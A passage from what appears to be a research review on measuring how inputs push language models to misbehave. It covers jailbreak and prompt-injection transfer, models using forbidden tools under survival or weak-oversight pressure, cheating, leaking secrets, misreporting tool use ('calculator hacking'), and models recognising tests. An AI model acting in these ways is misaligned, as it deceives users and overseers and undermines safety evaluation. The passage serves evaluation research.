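In this data, pairs with high similarity never showed weak transfer, while pairs with low similarity varied, and some transferred well. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and the researchers suggest that it strengthens with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large, giving 15 pairs, and three of the six are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. In a follow-up with three pairs of models, making one model more similar to the other also increased transfer, so similarity probably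 helps cause transfer.

The AUROC measures only how well the order of the inputs carries over. If the target had much higher resistance than the source, every success rate could fall sharply while the AUROC stayed about the same. A high value shows that the inputs that work best on one model tend to be the ones that work on the other, but a developer can't use it to predict whether they will work 50% or 5% of the time.

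Mixing many requests and strategies in the test also makes a good AUROC easier to get. Some requests are mild enough that most models answer them, and some strategies are weak on every model. These shared differences alone would make strength on one model predict success on another. Model ability may also contribute, because the judge gives higher scores to helpful answers, and a small model that fails to interpret an altered request gets a low score without refusing. The results therefore don't show how well strength predicts transfer among inputs of similar difficulty.

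### Training the same model again

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, looked for interactions in models that were as alike as possible. They started with 75 models of 1 billion parameters, three for each of 25 collections of text used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The three models for each collection differed only in the random seed that set their starting values and the order of the text. The researchers then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models. They sampled 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model didn't refuse.

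For every pair of models, they calculated the correlation between the two sets of non-refusal rates, corrected for sampling noise:

| What the two models share | Average correlation | Best template is the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 67% of pairs |
| Pretraining text, but not the run | 0.811 | 27% of pairs |
| Neither | 0.779 | – |

The last column uses 91 jailbreak templates, each a fixed text placed around a harmful request. In nearly three-quarters of model pairs that differed only in pretraining seed, the most effective template differed between the two models. Training on different text as well lowered the correlation only slightly more.

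A correlation of 0.811 is still high, since it means that one model's rates account for about two-thirds of the variation in the other's. Chang and colleagues also took the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model and found that they worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run. The two results are compatible if the leading templates are close in strength, because small interactions can then change which one ranks first without making the others much weaker. A tester can thus expect a strong group of prompts to remain strong on another model, but shouldn't expect the same prompt to rank first.

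To remove the shared differences that also affect the AUROC, the researchers estimated each template's average strength and each request's average difficulty for every model and subtracted both. This left the effect of particular pairings of template and request. On the prompts used for this test, sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation between models by 0.210 before the subtraction and by 0.525 after it. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, models from separate runs had a correlation of at most about 0.5 after the subtraction. Much of what makes a specific prompt work is therefore particular to one pretraining run, and it isn't just noise, because models from the same run share it.

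The text mattered more for how often a model failed to refuse overall, accounting for 49% of the variation between models in that rate. The pretraining run accounted for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. In the simple equation, the text seems to affect a model's resistance more than it affects the order of the prompts.

Results were similar for models of 150 and 300 million parameters, and when two of the researchers labeled a sample of responses. But all these models are tiny by current standards, and the experiment measured refusal, not whether the answers were harmful. The correlation of 0.984 also doesn't show that prompts keep their ranking when a company updates a model. The two versions in each pair were trained on the same safety examples in a different order, whereas a real update usually changes the examples.

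### Goals, threats and filler on 23 models

Jailbreaks are deliberate attacks, and the pressure from an ordinary task might carry over differently. Järviniemi and colleagues provide evidence from factorial experiments with 23 models from four companies. They fitted a regression to each of the 253 pairs of model and environment, then checked whether each significant effect had the direction they had predicted. The significant effects of instructions, goals and goal conflicts were usually in the predicted direction. Among the strategic factors, human review and whether misbehavior would achieve its purpose had the least consistent effects. These checks leave out the pairs without a significant effect, so they don't show that every model responds.

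The researchers also sorted the models into four groups by capability. Instructions to pursue a goal, to avoid misaligned actions and to act independently affected all four groups. Goal conflicts had larger effects in the more capable groups. Much of that trend came from the Claude 4.5 models in the ambiguous hardware-email environment, so the trend is weak evidence that capable models are generally more sensitive to such conflicts. For most of the 17 models with enough data, strategic factors accounted for 30% to 70% of what the 12 factors explained, with no clear trend by capability.

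Irrelevant filler pushed Anthropic's and Meta's models in opposite directions, had almost no effect on Google's, and had mixed effects on OpenAI's. Even a precise measurement of the effect in one company's models could therefore have been wrong for another's.

The overall rates suggest that a model doesn't have one resistance that covers every behavior:

| Model | Leaking confidential information (two environments) | Failing to flag a wrong automated decision | Failing to send the requested email |
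|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 17% | 22% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.1% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 3% | 53% |

Each of the three models has the highest rate in one column. If each model had a single level of resistance to pressure, the same model would have the highest rate in every column. Some of this variation reflects confusion about the task or reasonable caution, but a ranking of models from one environment is a poor guide to their ranking in another.

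Järviniemi and colleagues consider their comparisons between models less reliable than their results for individual models. The models differ in ability, training and how they treat a test. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test or an artificial scenario in 30% of the outputs the researchers scanned, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4. The same text may therefore amount to a different situation for each model. The researchers say a better analysis would give each model its own sensitivity to each factor and let that sensitivity vary between environments, but this would need many more environments than they could build.

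### The same messages on 12 models

PropensityBench sends every model the same messages, so it directly tests whether the size of their effect carries over. Without pressure, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 used the forbidden tool almost equally often, in 3.7% and 3.6% of runs. After all twelve messages, the rates were 77.8% and 12.2%, a rise in log-odds of 4.5 for Gemini and 1.3 for Claude. Both models had the same extra opportunities to use the tool. If the messages were equally strong for every model, two models with the same starting rate should have ended up close together.

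The order of the six kinds of pressure also differs between models. The figures below from Sehwag and colleagues are the percentages of runs in which the model used the forbidden tool:

| Model | Weak oversight | Money | More power | Scarce resources | Own survival | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.2 | 52.6 | 40.9 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.7 | 61.7 | 49.5 | 60.0 | 59.7 | 53.1 |
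| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.3 | 82.7 | 76.6 | 70.3 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.8 | 10.8 | 7.2 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 15.9 |
| Average of all 12 models | 48.2 | 49.0 | 42.8 | 48.2 | 45.3 | 46.4 |

For GPT-4o, the odds of using the tool were 2.2 times as high under weak oversight as under threats to the model's survival. For Llama 3.1 70B, they were a third lower under weak oversight. Scarce resources had the most effect on Claude Sonnet 4 and the least on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Repeated runs of the benchmark had a standard deviation of at most 2.5 points for these four models, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The kind of pressure matters quite a lot for some models, but the averages across models are much closer together because the differences partly cancel out.

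Sehwag and colleagues describe these sensitivities as specific to model families, but models from the same company can also differ. Of the six pressures, scarce resources had the least effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash but the second-largest effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 81.2%. The prospect of more power was the most consistent pressure, since it had the least effect on half of the 12 models and was never the most effective.

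Giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name raised the rate on all 12 models, so the direction of the effect carried over well, but its size varied between models. The log-odds rose by 2.0 for o4-mini, 1.9 for Claude Sonnet 4 and only 0.05 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an increase too small to distinguish from no change.

A model's general ability didn't predict its score under pressure. Across 12 models, the correlation between that score and a popular ranking of chat models was about 0.10. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.6, so a substantial relationship in either direction is still possible.

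The effect of a persona, an instruction to behave like a certain kind of character, also seems to depend on the model. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested five personas on seven models with three kinds of jailbreak, and found that the same persona could have very different effects depending on the model and the jailbreak. Earlier work had linked certain personality traits to higher susceptibility in general, but a trait that seems safe with one model and jailbreak may not be safe with others.

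### Transfer to frontier models

Tests on large commercial models usually report a transfer rate, the share of inputs effective on one model that also work on another. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that most prompt injections that worked on GPT-5, the most robust model in the test, also worked on the others. Injections that worked on less robust models transferred much less often. The simple equation predicts this, since an input strong enough to overcome high resistance is also strong enough to overcome low resistance.

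The asymmetry alone is weak evidence for that equation, though. Suppose 20 of 100 inputs work on a robust model and 60 work on a weaker one. If the two sets were unrelated, about 12 inputs would work on both by chance. The transfer rate would be 12/20 = 60% from the robust model to the weaker one and 12/60 = 20% in the other direction. If 18 inputs worked on both, the rates would be 90% and 30%. The ratio between the two directions is 3 in both cases, because it depends only on how many inputs work on each model. The evidence for a shared strength is that 90% is higher than the 60% expected by chance. Making that comparison requires the target model's overall success rate as well as the transfer rate.

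Results from 2026 give less evidence that inputs transfer from small models to large ones. In *JailBound* (2026), inputs developed on one open-weight model worked on several models from other families but much less often on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, with image inputs developed on a small open model, the ASR rose only from 24% to 26% on GPT-5 and fell from 30% to 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the rates for these two models are multiples of 2%, which suggests that the test used about 50 requests, few enough that chance could explain both changes.

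These transfer rates could be lower if a closed model has a higher resistance, or if a company runs separate filters that block an input before the model responds. They can also fall when researchers keep the inputs that score highest on one model, because this favors inputs that have a large positive interaction with that model or that scored high by chance. Neither advantage carries over to the next model, so the average effect should shrink even if the two models have the same resistance. Inputs that researchers wrote without testing them on any model would avoid this problem.

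Vaid's experiments, which include more recent models, also found large differences. An accepted cheat raised the odds of cheating far more for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-5.6 Terra, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. The experiment is too small to show whether the accepted cheat had any influence on Claude Opus 5.5. If that model would cheat once in a million attempts without the accepted cheat, even a push as large as the one on GPT-4.1 would leave cheating far too rare to observe.

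## Whether the measurements predict deployment and misuse

A measurement that holds on every model tested in the laboratory may not predict what happens once people use those models. A developer might want to forecast how often a behavior will occur in ordinary use, how often people trying to cause harm will get what they want from the model, or how much harm will follow. Each forecast depends on facts that a test of how strongly an input pushes the model doesn't measure.

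For ordinary use, the missing fact is how common each input is. If D(x) is the share of conversations in which a deployed model receives input x, the overall rate of the behavior is

rate = Σₓ D(x) · p(x)

where p(x) is the elicitation probability. Suppose one input raises p from 1% to 50% but turns up once in ten million conversations. On average it adds about half an output with the behavior per ten million conversations. Another input raises p only from 0.01% to 0.02%, but a million of those conversations contain it, so it adds 100. The first input is far stronger, with an odds ratio of 99 against 2, yet the second adds about 200 times as many cases.

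### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Developers can estimate this sum from a sample of their users' messages, without listing every input. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and keep each conversation up to that message. An unreleased model then writes the next reply, and a judge (GPT-5 with fixed instructions for each behavior) checks it for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Since the inputs appear in roughly the proportions in which users send them, the researchers use the share of replies with a given misbehavior as their forecast. After release, they apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model.

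Eleven of the categories concern content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool returned. The data consist of about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They exclude business accounts, conversations with file attachments, OpenAI's coding tool, and software that calls the models directly, so the results describe ordinary chat.

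### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test set. Both use real user messages, but OpenAI chose the Challenging Prompts because they had led earlier models to misbehave. The comparison covered nine content categories over three changes of model, for 27 cases in total. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), while Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%), which is close to chance.

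Replay's lead comes from five cases, three of which concern extremism. No challenging prompt in that category produced an unsafe output from any of the models, so the test set predicted no change in all three cases. Without extremism, replay scores 9 of 10 and the test set scores 7 of 10. A test that can't detect changes in a rare behavior has a weakness, but 13 cases are too few to establish the size of replay's advantage.

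The 92% also depends on hindsight, because before a release a developer can see only the size of the forecast change, not which rates will actually change by a factor of 1.5. In the rounded rates that Williams and colleagues publish, replay forecast a change of at least that size 12 times, and the direction was right in 10. Over all 27 cases, including those where little changed, forecasts from replay had the direction right in 20 and forecasts from the challenging prompts in 16.

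Replay also predicts the rate itself, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale between predicted and real rates across 60 pairs of category and model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some misbehaviors are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the real rates ran from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. The published figures for that model give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for assuming that every rate stayed the same as with GPT-5.2.

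The researchers had registered in advance the prediction that replay would beat this no-change forecast, and the final results don't support it. Replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average. It was closer to the truth in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and in only 3 of the other 9. They had also predicted that replay would beat rates estimated from the challenging prompts. The evidence for both predictions shifted as they revised the work. The table gives p-values, the chance of a result at least this favorable to replay if it had no real advantage:

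| Version of the GPT-5.4 forecasts | Against no change | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Made before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, before anyone on the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting two errors, with the outcomes known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Both corrections were unfavorable to the researchers' own method, and the researchers point out that the last result isn't confirmatory. The revision after release made the replay more realistic, which is a legitimate reason for better forecasts. But the only version that existed before the release had no significant advantage over either alternative.

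### Where the forecasts went wrong

Replay's largest error was on what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The rate for GPT-5.2 had been 11.0, so predicting no change from that model would have been off by a factor of only about 3.

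To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues later replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. This splits each error in two:

forecast / actual = (forecast / same-model replay) × (same-model replay / actual)

The first factor comes from using conversations with the older model, and the second from differences between the replay software and the real service. They can partly cancel. If using the old conversations doubles a forecast and the software cuts it to a quarter, the forecast ends up at half the true value. The software caused most of the largest errors. If it had copied the real service perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the cause was a difference in how the two systems sampled replies, which they have since fixed. But a developer can't run this check before release, because no conversations with the new model exist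 yet.

Rates also change while the model stays the same. For a typical category, the rate varied more between weeks within one release than it changed from one release to the next, although the biggest shifts came between releases. Changes OpenAI made to the standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. Sampling from the most recent weeks would probably improve predictions.

The forecast and the measured outcome can match closely and still both be wrong, because the same judge produced both. Suppose a misbehavior occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies and the judge wrongly flags one in every 10,000 harmless replies. The forecast and the measured outcome would then both be about 20 per 100,000, twice the true rate.

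Replay can miss failures that are new or very rare. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Jones and colleagues try to address such rare failures by extrapolating from the highest-scoring prompts. For new kinds of misbehavior, an automated audit searches the replayed conversations without a fixed list of categories. Williams and colleagues found that the audit would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. This is encouraging, but the test was retrospective and covered only one fairly common behavior.

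### Agents and public conversations

Replay is harder for agents, whose next step depends on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access.

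Another model then tried to tell the real sessions from the imitations. It mistook the imitation for the real one 49.5% of the time with all these aids and 11.6% of the time without them. A rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Replaying the same model also gave misbehavior rates similar to those in the real sessions, which is more direct evidence that the forecasts could work. Outside developers will find this method hard to copy because it requires the full state of the code.

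Researchers without private logs can replay public ones, such as WildChat, a collection of conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Replaying 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models gave estimated misbehavior rates that were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for the misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. An outside auditor can therefore get a rough idea of which misbehaviors are common, at least in chat, but is unlikely to detect small differences between models.

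### Strong prompts and common prompts

Challenging prompts failed at predicting frequency partly because of how OpenAI chose them. In this invented example, a test set contains only a rare kind of prompt on which the old model often failed:

| | Share of conversations | Old model misbehaves | New model misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts like those in the test | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 5% |
| All other prompts | The rest | 0.01% | 0.03% |
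| Overall rate in deployment | | 12 per 100,000 | 30.5 per 100,000 |

The test correctly shows that the new model resists these prompts much better. But the rate of the behavior in deployment has more than doubled because of a small change on ordinary prompts, which the test leaves out.

Something similar may have happened between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The share of challenging prompts that produced disallowed sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in real conversations rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. But replay also predicted a fall, so users may have changed what they asked for, or the replay may have differed from the real service.

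Prompt selection also biases comparisons between models. Prompts chosen because an old model failed on them will tend to cause fewer failures in the next model, just as inputs that researchers keep because they scored highest on one model tend to work less well on another. The new model can therefore look safer than the old one even when the two are equally safe.

The ratio between the rate on challenging prompts and the rate in real replies varies by category. GPT-5.4 produced harassment on 21.0% of the challenging prompts and in 0.063% of real replies, a ratio of about 330. For sexual content, the ratio was about 60. Williams and colleagues therefore fitted a separate line for each category, relating the logarithms of the two rates on three earlier models. Fitting a line requires estimating two parameters, so three points provide little check on the fit. For help with non-violent wrongdoing,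 the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 11.4 per 100,000.

A concentrated set, however, needs far fewer outputs to measure strength. Estimating a rate of 20% with a standard error one-fifth of the rate takes about 100 outputs, while estimating a rate of 12 per 100,000 with the same relative precision takes about 208,000. A developer who wants to know whether a new safeguard weakens a particular jailbreak would learn little from a random sample, because nearly all of the conversations in it would have nothing to do with that jailbreak. But the rate measured on a concentrated set should not be treated as a forecast of how often the behavior will occur in deployment.

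### When models recognize a test

A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. This contributes to the evaluation gap, the difference between a model's test results and its behavior in use. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now distinguish tests from deployment more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

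Williams and colleagues measured how recognizable various tests are. They showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own behavior and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. In two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on every measure of this kind.

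A model's ability to recognize a test when asked doesn't prove that it acts differently during the test. If it does act differently, the effect on a measurement of pressure depends on what reveals the test. Suppose recognition lowers the log-odds of misbehavior by the same amount on the baseline input and on the input under study. Both absolute rates are then too low, but the measured pressure is correct. If the element under study is what reveals the test, as a melodramatic threat to replace the model might, the measured pressure is wrong too. A threat that would add 2 to the log-odds in real use, but subtracts 1.5 by making the scenario look like a test, would appear to add only 0.5.

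### People who seek harm

The rate of harmful replies in ordinary traffic doesn't measure how easily a determined person can misuse a model. GPT-5.4 helped with violent wrongdoing in 15.9 of every 100,000 sampled replies. That could mean that about 16 of every 100,000 requests sought such help and the model always gave it, or that 1,600 did and the model helped with 1% of them.

People who seek harm also choose their inputs, try again after a refusal and move to another model if the first one won't help. If such a person makes Nₘ independent attempts on each model m, with a success probability of pₘ per attempt, the chance of at least one success is

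1 − Πₘ (1 − pₘ)^Nₘ

where Π means multiplying over all the models. Twenty attempts on a well-guarded model with p = 0.1% succeed about 2% of the time. Twenty more on a weakly guarded model with p = 20% bring the total to nearly 99%. Cutting the first model's p to zero would hardly change this result.

Recent cyberattacks follow this pattern. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks carried out with AI assistance. The agency found attackers combining automated attack software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said that the safeguards on older models are easy to overcome. If one attempt fails, attackers can open a new session and try again, which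 Loui said had worked well enough for many of them.

An attack success rate (ASR) for the best-guarded model, measured with one attempt per goal, therefore has little bearing on whether such an attacker succeeds. ASR@N on the weakest model that is good enough for the task would be more relevant. Capability matters because a model that complies may still be unable to do the work. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can still prevent attacks that only those models make possible. The attacks the NCSC has seen exploit known weaknesses and don't require the most capable models. The agency believes good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

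### What misuse records leave out

Developers have published detailed records of misuse that might help check whether laboratory measurements predict it. In one of the largest, Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on who the person seemed to be, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

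These shares cover only 832 of the accounts the company banned, chosen because investigators had enough detail to classify the activity. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. A change in which accounts were selected could also produce it. If investigators document 100 higher-risk accounts and 200 low-risk ones, the higher-risk share is 33%. If they later document the same 100 but only 80 low-risk ones, the share rises to 56%.

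Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of misuse, from fraud to weapons development. It presents its cases as the most notable of the preceding months, not as typical misuse, so they show what is possible but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

Several things are missing from such records:

- **Failed attempts.** To compute a success rate, researchers need the number of people who tried and gave up after a refusal. A list of banned accounts doesn't supply it, even if some of those accounts failed.
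- **Undetected use.** A developer can count only what its detection systems and investigators find. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations, so the activity ran under a legitimate customer's credentials.
- **Use of other models.** A developer can't see what a banned user does next on a competitor's service, or on an open-weight model running on the user's own computer.

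A safeguard can look more effective than it is if the developer doesn't count people who switch to another model. Suppose 100 people succeed in misusing a model. A new safeguard cuts that to 50, but 40 of the 50 people it stops then succeed with a different model. The developer records a 50% drop in successful misuse, while the total across all models falls by only 10%, from 100 people to 90.

The difficulty extends beyond cyberattacks to scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images. The use of AI-generated content for these purposes is well documented, but Bengio and colleagues found that systematic data on how common and severe the harms are remain limited.

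There may be no public study of whether prompt-level measurements predict recorded misuse. Guru and colleagues compare banned accounts with one another but not with any model's attack success rate. Williams and colleagues' forecasts for the public cover only chat, and their coding sessions came from OpenAI employees. In Anthropic's sample, however, 80% of the people had misused its coding agent, Claude Code.

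A direct test would measure several models' ASRs at different numbers of attempts before release, then sample the malicious requests each model receives after release, including those it refuses. Ban counts alone could even reverse the apparent relationship between ASR and misuse, because they also depend on how many attackers choose each model. If attackers avoid the model with the lowest ASR, it will have few recorded cases both because it refuses and because fewer attackers try it. If it is also the most capable model, it may attract more attackers and have more recorded cases than a model that complies readily.

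### From a harmful output to harm

Suppose researchers did know how often misuse succeeds. The expected harm would still depend on what people do with the output:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × average added harm per success

"Added" means compared with what the same person would have done without the model. Anthropic calls this difference uplift and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Like pressure, uplift is measured against a baseline, but this baseline never happened. So an investigator can establish that a criminal used a model at every stage of a theft without knowing whether the theft would have failed without it.

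Some successful misuse causes far more harm than others. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes banned accounts whose operators used ChatGPT to promote a fake research institute. The campaign seems to have reached fairly small audiences. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals who used Claude stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. A test that counted each harmful output as one success would give the two cases the same score. When a few cases cause most of the harm, even an accurate count of successes predicts total harm poorly.

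Guru and colleagues' risk score measures how concerning a case is rather than forecasting harm, and they note that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. A common way to calculate cyber risk is to multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues add their components instead, because they want to catch a person who has built working malware before anyone uses it.

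Harm can also lag behind capability. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been fixing security flaws at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) again reported no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a marked rise, which it dated back to September. Some of the lag may be in the reporting, since organizations take time to notice an attack and identify its tools. A researcher comparing capability tests with recorded harm in October would probably have found little connection.

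Future records may miss more attacks. The automated attacks are easy to detect for now because they generate a lot of suspicious activity, but *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's warning that later tools could be stealthier. Recorded attacks could then fall even as actual attacks increase.

### Worst-case tests as a bound

Someone who designs adversarial tests could reply that they were never meant to forecast frequency. Their purpose is to limit how bad things can get. If M is the highest elicitation probability of any input that users can find, then

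Σₓ D(x) · p(x) ≤ M

for every possible mix of those inputs. The developer doesn't need to know what people will ask, which is a great advantage when the people in question are adapting to the safeguards. For a harm severe enough that one success is too many, the frequency in ordinary chat is beside the point.

Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They could decide this without estimating how many novices would try. Williams and colleagues likewise consider stress tests essential for rare, severe failures and present replay as an addition to them.

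The argument is sound, but it requires knowing M, and a test gives only a lower limit on M, set by the strongest input the testers found. That limit is a reasonable estimate only if the testers had at least as much skill, time and access as the people they stand in for. M also bounds the chance of success for only a single attempt. If M is 0.1%, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts could still have up to a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

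The failure rate on a set of difficult prompts isn't necessarily an upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. GPT-5.4 produced no unsafe outputs on the challenging prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, yet it helped with such wrongdoing in 11.4 of every 100,000 real replies. These results are compatible because a small test can show no failures when the underlying rate is that low.

A more serious problem for the argument is that models may recognize tests. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, it may behave worse in use than in its worst test result, however skilled the testers are. If an attacker can switch models, the relevant M is the highest among all models capable enough for the task, including open models whose developers can no longer restrict access.

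## How to report a measurement of pressure

A reported measurement is easy to misread without the details of the test. Claude Opus 4.5's attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt and 63.0% for a hundred come from a fixed pool of attacks on agents that use software tools. VentureBeat's comparison of system cards wrongly attributes them to an adaptive attacker in coding environments. In the adaptive coding test, the rate with reasoning on was 10.0% after 200 attempts.

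### What a reader needs to know

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The estimand, in one sentence | Comparing numbers that measure different things |
| The baseline input, in full | Crediting a threat or deadline with the effect of a longer prompt |
| Model version, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), safeguards and sampling settings | Treating two configurations as the same system |
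| Numbers of prompts, wordings and outputs | Mistaking many outputs from a few prompts for broad evidence |
| Attempts allowed and the stopping rule | Mistaking extra attempts for a stronger push |
| The judge's error rates for each model and input | Mistaking a change in writing style for a change in behavior |
| An interval that treats the prompt as the unit | Claiming more precision than the prompts can support |
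| Both absolute rates, with counts, beside the odds ratio | Mistaking a large relative change for a common behavior |
| How the researchers chose the inputs | Presenting the best of many tries as typical |

A one-sentence estimand might be "the factor by which a one-hour deadline multiplies the odds that Model A cheats on its first attempt at a coding task from Collection C". It specifies the input, the model, the behavior, the number of attempts and the population of tasks. Researchers who can't write such a sentence probably haven't decided what they are measuring.

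Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for researchers who want to compare ASRs:

1. Define what the test measures, for example with a probabilistic threat model.
2. Choose estimands that are worth comparing and that would support the intended conclusion.
3. Check that complying with each test request would really count as a success.
4. Report the judge's accuracy separately for each target system and jailbreak, and correct the estimates if the error rates differ substantially.

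Measuring pressure means comparing a model's behavior on two inputs, so all four apply even to a study of one model. The fourth means checking the judge separately on outputs from the baseline input and from the input under study. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Readers can seldom correct this unless the researchers logged the result of every attempt.

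Official guidance on evaluation covers some of the same ground, though it was written for other kinds of tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 draft from the US standards institute NIST, has a section on analyzing and reporting results. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, excludes red teaming and tests of propensity, but much of its advice still applies. It recommends checking an automated judge against human verdicts on a representative sample. It also recommends that evaluators who revise a test along the way record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, which would also help readers spot circular analysis.

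The Network also distinguishes between scoring outputs and eliciting them. Scoring should be the same for every model, but the prompts may differ, depending on what evaluators want to measure. Giving every model the same inputs measures how strongly those inputs push each one, while tuning the inputs to each model estimates how far each can be pushed. A report should specify which method evaluators used, because a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

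### Stopping rules, sample sizes and intervals

The stopping rule matters because stopping at a convenient moment biases the estimate. Suppose a prompt succeeds 5% of the time, and a tester samples outputs until the first success, then reports the success rate as one divided by the number of attempts. Averaged over many such tests, the reported rate would be about 16%, three times the true rate. Fixing the number of outputs in advance avoids this bias.

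A small study can also miss a real push. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts per condition, with one output per prompt and a one-sided test at the 5% level. With 520 prompts per condition, the chance is about 23%. A result that isn't statistically significant is therefore weak evidence that an input has no effect.

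The right interval depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes a 2026 publication on statistical models for evaluation, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Only the interval for the wider population has to account for the choice of questions, so two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not in the wider population. The claim that deadlines make a model cheat is usually about the wider population.

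For pressure, each prompt usually has a baseline version and a version with the element under study. Researchers can calculate the difference between the two success rates for each prompt and treat these differences as the data:

standard error = s / √K

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences and K is the number of prompts. If s is 20 percentage points and there are 150 prompts, the standard error is 1.6 points, and a 95% interval extends about 3.2 points on either side of the average. This s already includes the noise from sampling only a few outputs per prompt. For an odds ratio, researchers can draw whole prompts at random with replacement, recalculate the ratio, repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

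### What a result of zero supports

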